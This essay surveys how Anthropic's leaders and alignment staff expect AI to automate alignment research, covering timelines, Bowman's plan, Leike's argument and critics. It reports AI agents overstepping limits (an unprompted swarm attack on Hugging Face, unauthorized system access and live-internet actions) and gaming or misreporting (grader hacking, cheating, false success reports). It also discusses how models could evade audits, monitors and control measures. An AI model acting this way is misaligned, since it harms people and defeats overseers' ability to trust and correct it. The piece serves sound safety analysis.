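# What Anthropic's leaders and alignment staff say about AI automating alignment research

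## When Anthropic's leaders expect AI that could do the research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend, and to check that they do. A typical project trains a model in a new way, tests how it behaves, and tries to establish whether good behaviour will last in untested situations. Researchers do nearly all of this on computers. They write code, run training jobs, read transcripts and argue about what the results mean. An automated alignment researcher would be an AI system that could propose, run and interpret such experiments with little human help.

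Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has practical reasons to want AI that can do alignment research. Few people have the right skills, while a company can run many copies of a capable model at once. AI also speeds up work on making models more capable, so safety work that stays at human speed is likely to fall behind. One outside critic, in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, summed up part of the company's strategy as a race to roughly human-level AI that helps align systems smarter than people.

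Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has published a plan for handing much of alignment research to AI. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at the company, earlier co-led a similar effort at OpenAI and argues that the automated researcher is close. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, have mostly written about when very capable AI will arrive. Even if their forecasts are right, it would still be unclear whether that AI could do alignment research or should be trusted to do it.

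### The definition and its date

Amodei set out what he meant by "powerful AI" in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of October 2024 on the good that AI could do. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in full. It describes a model, or several models working together, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.
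- It has every interface available to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
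- Its developer can reuse the training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software may hold them back.
- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them tuned for particular jobs.

Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning enough copies of a genius-level AI to populate a country. In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027.

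In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. In *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, the technology site The Decoder took this as effectively admitting that he had no clear timeline either.

### From a possibility to an expectation

In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company listed four properties this time: intellect matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners, command of digital interfaces, independent work over hours, days or weeks, and control of physical equipment. It dropped the millions of fast copies from the list but kept the comparison to a country of geniuses. Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction it wrote more firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration",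 which ends in January 2029.

On its website, Anthropic announced the submission in stronger words: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This turned an earliest date into an expected one and excluded most of 2027. Anthropic credited the forecast to "Machines of Loving Grace", but the essay doesn't support the new date, because Amodei had offered 2026 only as an early possibility. The announcement also cited as evidence Anthropic's newest products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, along with other companies' systems. Those releases may have justified more confidence in March than in October.

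Readers have to guess how much confidence "we expect" conveys. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research noted that some of the company's phrases suggest odds above 50 percent and others perhaps 25 percent, and he settled on about 50. He also made the definition testable, reasoning that AI that met it could fully or almost fully automate AI research and development, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies or laboratories, and take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people do remotely. If AI is obviously capable of none of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

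Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. He relied mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task, in human working time, AI can complete at least half the time. The trend pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, well short of what Anthropic's date required. Greenblatt worked backwards from a system finished in March 2027 to a timeline in which AI automates research engineering (building and running experiments) by December 2026 and all AI research and development by February 2027.

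In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and he restored the caveat that it could also be considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. He presented the one-to-two-year interval as the one he had given in 2024, but fifteen months had passed, so it now ran from early 2027 to early 2028. The March 2025 announcement had put the expected arrival no later than early 2027.

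He based the forecast on the smooth improvement of AI systems over a decade, as developers added computing power and training tasks, and on the fact that AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He thought this loop might be one to two years from the point where one generation of AI "autonomously builds the next", a process called recursive self-improvement.

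In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had "reluctantly" come to believe there is a 60 percent or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the forecast as a model "fully training its successor", which is a somewhat stronger claim, since a company might have a system that could do this and choose not to use it that way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark argued mainly from benchmark trends and gave a 30 percent chance for 2027.

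That 30 percent is hard to reconcile with the 2025 announcement. If powerful AI can automate AI research, as Greenblatt read the definition, a company that expects powerful AI by early 2027 should put the odds for 2027 well above 30 percent. Clark's condition that no human be involved may be more demanding than anything in Amodei's list, or the expectation may have weakened.

### How much of the definition today's models meet

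Models in December 2026 come closest to the definition in mathematics. In January, Amodei said only that they were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. They have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, which meets that part of the definition. Programming is not far behind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models that could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier were now writing most of the leading AI companies' software. Models only partly meet the standard across "most relevant fields". Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, so success there is weak evidence that models can write extremely good novels or know which biology experiment is worth a year of work.

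Models also partly meet the requirement for independent work. *The Adolescence of Technology* cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. Less than a year later, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Working reliably for weeks in most fields would be a further advance. The requirement for interfaces is partly met too. Models can use the channels on Amodei's list, but he specified that they use each one with more skill than the most capable humans.

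Controlling equipment is the least demanding item, because a model that writes and runs code can in principle operate any instrument that takes commands from a computer. The number of copies is hard to judge from outside a company. Models have shown that they can collaborate, though the best-known case is alarming. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described them as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

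Greenblatt's most checkable test is the automation of AI research. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI "isn't yet capable" of building successor after successor without human intervention and understanding, but may be in the near future. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The central part of the forecast is therefore still unmet, with seven months left before Greenblatt's cut-off.

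Even so, his 6 percent now looks too low. He had doubted that AI would greatly accelerate its own development before it could fully automate research engineering. Amodei reports that progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, and that the main cause is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

### What powerful AI would still need

The definition of powerful AI does not mention alignment research. In January, Amodei discussed alignment as a question about the geniuses themselves, asking what their intentions are and whether they share our values. He said their motives could range from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". He rejected the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks people who make it mistake a vague conceptual story for proof. But he called training "more an art than a science" and warned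 that a fault could arise in training and stay hidden in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

Alignment is an odd subject to delegate to powerful AI, because the system asked for a method of aligning the next model may have the very fault the method is supposed to remove. Engineers can build and measure a battery that an AI designs, but a flawed alignment method could look convincing to the people who read it. They would need what researchers call scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise work they cannot easily judge themselves.

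AI may also lack the skill to do some alignment research. Part of the work is much like other AI research, in which researchers train a model, measure it, change something and repeat. AI that automates AI research should be able to do that part. The rest is fuzzy tasks, which have no objective score, such as deciding which question matters or when a result is too good to believe. We can infer little about an AI's research taste in these tasks from its ability in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't.

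A company would also have to assign AI copies to alignment research. The same copies could equally well make the next model more capable, and competition rewards using them that way. In *The Checklist*, Bowman wants Anthropic to have largely solved the alignment of early transformative AI (his term for AI that could replace a human in any remote job) by the time such systems can automate large parts of research. Amodei forecasts roughly when AI will be that capable, but not when its alignment will be largely solved.

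### Slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His main reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was the feedback loop that he had described in January as a reason to expect powerful AI soon. Left unchecked, it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their performance, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

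He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same.

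In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the models of that time for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four areas Amodei wants to spend that time on, which are operational excellence (such as monitoring and cleaner training environments), alignment training, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing. Testing needs the time because more capable models get better at appearing aligned.

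In this argument, AI is mainly the thing being studied. Amodei (2026) gives it a more active role in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he expects AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This claim is about defence and falls well short of predicting that Claude will work out how to align its successors.

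Alongside the November essay, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, relays Amodei's statement that the company had earlier kept its Mythos model from release for four months.

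The measure most relevant to automated research is a waiting period. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation. As worded, the restriction covers capabilities research, so it would let a company use its newest model for alignment research first, giving safety work a short head start.

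Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think safe development was impossible.

Some critics doubt that he should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the proposal may be sincere but observed that slower progress at the frontier would also help the leading companies strategically. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a point in its training cycle where pretraining would have paused anyway. An outsider cannot rule that out,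 but embedded evaluators could settle the question.

Others object that the plan is too small for the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful practice will make the risks of AI very small. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. They do not believe that anyone is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

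Their modelling suggests that the current measures would delay AI progress only briefly. They estimate that the six-week pretraining delay, with other research continuing, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, but even the largest is well under the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

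Amodei puts the leading American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown of a year or two would erase their lead unless China also slowed, either by agreement or because export controls on chips held it back. He supports both an agreement and export controls. Lifland's group thinks international coordination is probably necessary, because the slowdown it wants is far longer than the lead.

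The two sides also have different goals. Amodei wants to greatly reduce the risk before models reach a critical level, while Lifland's group wants high confidence about systems far beyond that level. A year or two might be enough for the first goal but far too short for the second, unless automated researchers could do many years of alignment work in that time. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating this work "nebulous".

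## Sam Bowman's plan to hand alignment research to AI

Bowman published *The Checklist* in September 2024, while leading a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It lists what he thinks Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, must do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He wrote that the list was his own best guess, that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company, and that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points. But he drew heavily on discussions with them, so the plan gives some indication of how the company's staff were thinking.

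Bowman started from assumptions that he thought plausible enough to plan around, though he was certain of none. He assumed that if transformative AI (TAI) is possible, developers will probably build it this decade, in a business and political world not wildly different from the present one. TAI could then speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within "just a few months or years". He also assumed that alignment takes real effort, and more of it as systems get more powerful. The short gap between TAI and substantially superhuman systems is a large part of the case for handing alignment research to AI.

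### What has to be ready, and when

Bowman divides the plan into three chapters. In the first, "Preparation", models are not yet TAI. The company has to stay close to the frontier because its safety research needs access to the strongest models. By the time models can automate large parts of research, it must also know how to get a lot of useful work out of them without anything going badly wrong. Bowman's main hope for this was scalable oversight. He saw the main obstacles as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and the limits of human attention. He also wanted safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

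The next chapter is "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". In this chapter, models match human experts but are not dramatically superhuman, and people can at least loosely follow how they succeed. The company relies largely on human-level automated researchers to work out how to align far stronger systems. These researchers would have an advantage over people working in 2024 because the models they could study would be much closer to the ones that need aligning. Before the chapter ends, the company must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment. Bowman would also accept a substitute that he considers almost as difficult, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), if it rules out a catastrophic loss of control.

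The last chapter, "Life after TAI", contains no tasks because Bowman hoped none would remain. If the company still had major decisions to make, he thought it should help hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

Bowman tolerates imperfect alignment in early TAI because the company would not trust it with its highest-stakes decisions, and people would be fairly likely to catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But a substantially superhuman system could undermine the company's safety and security "rapidly and decisively", so there might be no second attempt. The early standard is still demanding. Bowman considered aligning only an in-house research assistant and having experts watch it closely, but thought this would leave the company in a very delicate position. The company also needs models it can release widely, partly to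 stay in business.

The plan is difficult because it relies on imperfectly aligned AI researchers to produce the perfect solution. Bowman's safeguard is that people keep enough "situational awareness" to be confident in their own assessment of how the work is going, though he did not say how much is enough. He also expected models in this period to reason strategically without writing their thoughts down, which could let them influence the results of any tests they recognized.

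Bowman also expected engineers' time to remain a limit, because Anthropic would probably not give models full access to change its code and infrastructure without a breakthrough in verifying their alignment.

### The missing middle

Ryan Greenblatt, who later judged Anthropic's 2027 forecast unlikely, wrote a long reply to the plan. He objected that Bowman required a perfect solution to alignment but listed no concrete research that might produce one. He thought there were few plausible candidates and that all of them would probably fail. He also wanted Bowman to explain clearly what end state the plan aimed for. As he read it, the company would solve alignment and then leave matters to the government, which might build wildly superhuman AI as fast as it could.

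Greenblatt proposed pausing AI development at roughly the level of top human experts. Developers would first use such systems under AI control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that should prevent disaster even if the systems are misaligned. They would then try to make the systems trustworthy enough that people could defer to them on questions whose answers nobody can check. Greenblatt wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built wildly superhuman AI, whereas Anthropic's pacing measures of November 2026 provide a delay of weeks. He would put huge amounts of AI labour into making the longer delay possible, for example by improving the satellite tracking of data centres so that countries could verify an agreement.

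His alternative also has a gap. When another commenter asked how he would align even the expert-level systems, he answered with a mixture of moonshots and "huge amounts of science". He admitted that he had no amazing proposals, but said most realistic plans have a gap at least as large. His plan requires less difficult alignment work, since its first target is a system about as clever as the people checking it, but it depends much more on politics.

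Zvi Mowshowitz compared the plan to that of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan goes from collecting underpants to profit with only a question mark in between. He thought carrying out Bowman's list would leave the world far better off than ignoring it, but he found no explanation in it of how to solve alignment. Mowshowitz is right that the explanation is missing, though Bowman left it out partly because he expected AI systems to work out the solution. Some readers thought this was reasonable and pointed to early prototypes, such as an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments. Others replied that success with weak systems is little evidence of whether the approach would work on a superintelligence.

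Another commenter objected to Bowman's narrow definition of alignment as developers' ability to steer their systems with confidence. The commenter asked why anyone should expect developers, or governments able to coerce them, to steer in a good direction, and complained that the plan left philosophical problems to outside consensus or future institutions. The commenter thought developers could at least try to make AI more competent at philosophy. This matters for automated research because deciding what a model ought to do is partly a philosophical question, and researchers can't check the answer by experiment. Greenblatt agreed that automated researchers would need this competence before people could defer to them. He suggested testing it on hard questions with checkable answers, perhaps in string theory. A good result would be encouraging, but skill in physics may not carry over to questions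 about values.

### Catching failures instead of preventing them

Bowman was travelling when the plan went up for discussion and did not expect to answer many comments. The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay in which he largely gives up on understanding alignment in time. He writes that a definitive solution could easily take many years, and that competition means developers cannot count on being able to wait. He proposes to catch misalignment and correct it, as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter.

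The method is a loop:

1. Developers start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it into a helpful, honest agent with the usual techniques.
2. Several times along the way they audit it with many methods in parallel. They might inspect its internal workings, or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant.
3. If an audit reveals a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, for instance by reading training logs or testing earlier versions of the model.
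4. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again.
5. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.
6. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning returns them to the search for a cause.

Bowman gives a small example from Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed it.

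The strategy depends on two guesses that Bowman says he is not certain of: that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which comes through it is very likely to be aligned. The second is more doubtful, because retraining a model until it stops setting off an alarm may remove the fault or may only teach the model to avoid the alarm. Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a dangerous model through. To test the checks, he would have researchers who know every one of them build a misaligned model designed to evade them all. If the researchers succeed, the checks need work. We learn less if they fail, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

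Bowman argues that half a dozen imperfect checks should be enough for a model at the level of human experts. To evade them, the model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that researchers can read. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from many staged ones. If trends in model design continued, it would have to do this with little more silent reasoning than the models of 2025 could manage.

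The essay matters for automated research because the first AI researchers will take on the first alignment projects that later work depends on. If they are misaligned and people know it, the company loses the help of its best tools. If people don't know it, the AI researchers could sabotage the work unnoticed. Bumpers are therefore a way to get safely into the period when AI does alignment research. Bowman expects them to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman, and he again relies on automated researchers to find something better by then, which doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection.

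### How the plan looks in late 2026

Bowman was right that AI would speed up AI research, but the speedup has come earlier in his sequence than he planned for. METR, which had access to internal data, studied the speedup in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the gain.

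Anthropic treats such a doubling as a safety threshold. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this claim on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all its research staff. The large acceleration that Bowman expected during the TAI period has therefore begun before TAI exists, and is using up the time he had set aside for preparation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would put the gap between TAI and far stronger systems at the short end of Bowman's range.

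The one job Bowman reserved for people, understanding the work, is already getting harder. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had missed such accelerations in the past until after they happened, and warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including concerning behaviour by AI systems. This may well be the only practical way to read so much material, but it gives AI part of the supervision that Bowman wanted people to do. Anthropic recognizes the danger and recommends that analysts at this stage consider whether AI has manipulated much of their evidence.

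Bowman's expectation about engineers has only partly held up. Models now do most of the programming, so writing code is much less of a bottleneck. The part about restricted access has held up better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring of Claude's use inside the company, sandboxes that confine it, and reviews of code changes. In 2024, Greenblatt predicted that a company would find it unacceptable to keep AI out of this work, and urged Anthropic to prepare for allowing it.

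The bumpers had a hard test in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, so detection had worked as Bowman hoped. But Anthropic had not corrected the faults, and the loop needs both detection and correction.

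Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Bowman predicted in 2024 that this change would come in the TAI period, and it weakens his 2025 argument that no model could evade every check.

It also makes interpretability more important, just as Anthropic has lowered its ambitions there. In 2024 Bowman described a deep effort to understand models' mechanisms as one of the company's main bets, and said it might eventually come close to proving that a model has some safety property. Greenblatt gave this effort less than a 10 percent chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards work that should help safety immediately or within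 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and it runs monitors based on such interpretability tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The new tools suit the bumpers strategy well, but they are far from providing the strong assurances that Bowman wanted from interpretability.

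Anthropic has also largely dropped the structure behind Bowman's plan. He tied each chapter to the company's AI Safety Levels, graded sets of precautions for increasingly dangerous models. The current Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, uses the levels only for precautions already in place. For future capabilities, Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should make to show that its systems are safe. Bowman had expected something similar for early TAI. He wanted the company to argue its case from evidence because nobody could specify the right tests in advance.

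The policy departs further from his plan on pausing. Under the plan he described in 2024, Anthropic would pause if it could not fully and demonstrably control a risk. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it needs time to match competitors with strong safety measures, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, preferred this honesty to promises the company would not keep, but left open whether the change would do more good than harm.

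Bowman had proposed testing such a policy by imagining that another company adopted it and put someone in charge who thought the risks were nonsense. A good policy would still make that company behave safely, or at least fail publicly. A standard based on arguments will struggle to pass this test, because a sceptic can accept a weak argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may judge such arguments very differently. Bowman wanted a widely trusted outside body to judge them instead, and called this the most urgent safety need that Anthropic could not meet itself.

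METR now does some of that work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. METR was free to publish that disagreement. But METR reports that, in the wider assessment of acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. METR also has no power to stop a release.

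## Jan Leike's argument that a human-level automated researcher is enough

Bowman's plan gives the hardest alignment work to automated researchers without explaining how they would do it. Jan Leike has been trying to build such researchers since 2023, and he argues that they only need to be about as good as people at alignment research.

At OpenAI, Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gives the goal as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI could then run on vast amounts of computing power. To align the first one, the team planned to have AI help people judge its work and to search automatically for bad behaviour. The team would then deliberately train some misaligned models to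 test whether these checks caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview from that month, Filan (2023) asked Leike what the automated researcher would do. Leike expected AI to take over the work task by task. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, so that the same staff could produce perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much research. He divided the tasks into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and questions particular to alignment, such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He thought the field would automate the engineering anyway, so his team had to work out how to automate answering the alignment questions.

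The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that it never received the promised computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month to "continue the superalignment mission", according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic*. His new team would work on scalable oversight, on weak-to-strong generalization (getting good performance from a strong model with only a weaker supervisor) and on automated alignment research. The OpenAI team's original four-year deadline falls in mid-2027.

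### The argument in four steps

In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, an essay with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Its central argument, with the last step filled in from the 2023 interview, runs as follows:

1. Researchers do not have to align superintelligence themselves. They have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.
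2. This model works at their own level and in their own field, so they can read and understand what it is doing.
3. If people are capable of working out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher is capable of it too.
4. Researchers can therefore hand over the problem. The first automated researcher aligns a somewhat better version of itself, which aligns the next, until one of them can do the very different research that superintelligence requires.

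The argument depends mostly on people's ability to check the work. If the model were a mediocre researcher, its developers would notice the lack of progress and could try something else. But if they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they may approve a flawed successor, believe they have succeeded, and build every later generation on that mistake.

The first step may also be harder than it looks. In 2023, Filan suggested to Leike that a useful alignment researcher has to be clever, creative and very good at thinking about misalignment, and that such a system may already be dangerous. Aligning it could then require the solution it was supposed to find. Leike answered that this depends on the order in which models acquire skills. He proposed measuring how good they are at deceiving people or smuggling out their own weights, and comparing that with how much they help with alignment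 research. At least some of the dangerous skills have come early. By the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computer systems, but nobody could yet rely on them for the less measurable parts of alignment research.

Another of Leike's answers in 2023 was that an automated researcher needs no long-term goals. People could give it small, separate tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a new paper, and combine the results. Training a model this way might make it less capable, but its developers could accept that if they used it only in-house, where it wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. In the 2026 essay, he expects the automated researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models. That lets safeguards improve along with the models, but Anthropic sells those models, so they have to compete with other companies'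 products.

The third step compares the model with people, so if alignment is beyond human ability, the argument gives no reason to think a human-level model would manage it. And when people do solve a hard scientific problem, it usually takes a whole field decades, and many of its members are wrong along the way.

### Whether people can check the work

Leike himself gave one reason for doubt in 2023. If AI did the work of millions of people, he told Filan, "there's no way you'll be able to look at all of it", and reviewers would miss important bugs. He was explaining why training on ordinary human feedback would stop working, but the point applies equally to a human-level researcher. People might be able to understand any one of its papers but have time to read only a few. If automation multiplies a team's output by 100, each result gets about a hundredth as much attention as before.

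Reading everything might not be enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong assurances of safety even if the AI doing it has no hidden agenda. The four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute and thank Leike, among others, for reviewing the paper. They borrow his distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, and fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though nobody can fully specify what makes it one. The researchers are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is systematically wrong.

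Leike is confident because alignment research is his team's own field of expertise. But experts can share a mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Physicists corrected this mistake because experiments eventually exposed it.

Alignment researchers have less opportunity to recover from mistakes, because they cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Capabilities researchers usually have an easier time, because they can run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the first clear evidence may be the behaviour of a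 misaligned model already in use.

The authors expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being evaluated. Later systems may rely on concepts that no reviewer can follow.

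They also cite some current failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These results show that models will present bad work as good when a task is too hard for them. The figures don't measure how much bad work gets past a careful reviewer, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and caught the cheating.

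### Errors that copies share

Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, had raised a related objection in a reply to Leike's essay. He argued that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. Copies of one model, or a few closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them. That makes it less safe to infer that the model could solve a problem because people could. Even if a model matched any individual researcher, a thousand copies of it could still make a worse scientific community than a thousand different people.

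Shared errors matter most when someone has to combine many findings into one verdict. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each offer evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose each paper had a 20 percent chance of looking reassuring even if the model were scheming. If the papers' errors were independent, the chance of all ten misleading us would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If the papers would be wrong only if an assumption they all share failed, the chance would still be 20 percent. Each paper may be sound given that assumption, so a reviewer could check all ten and miss the problem.

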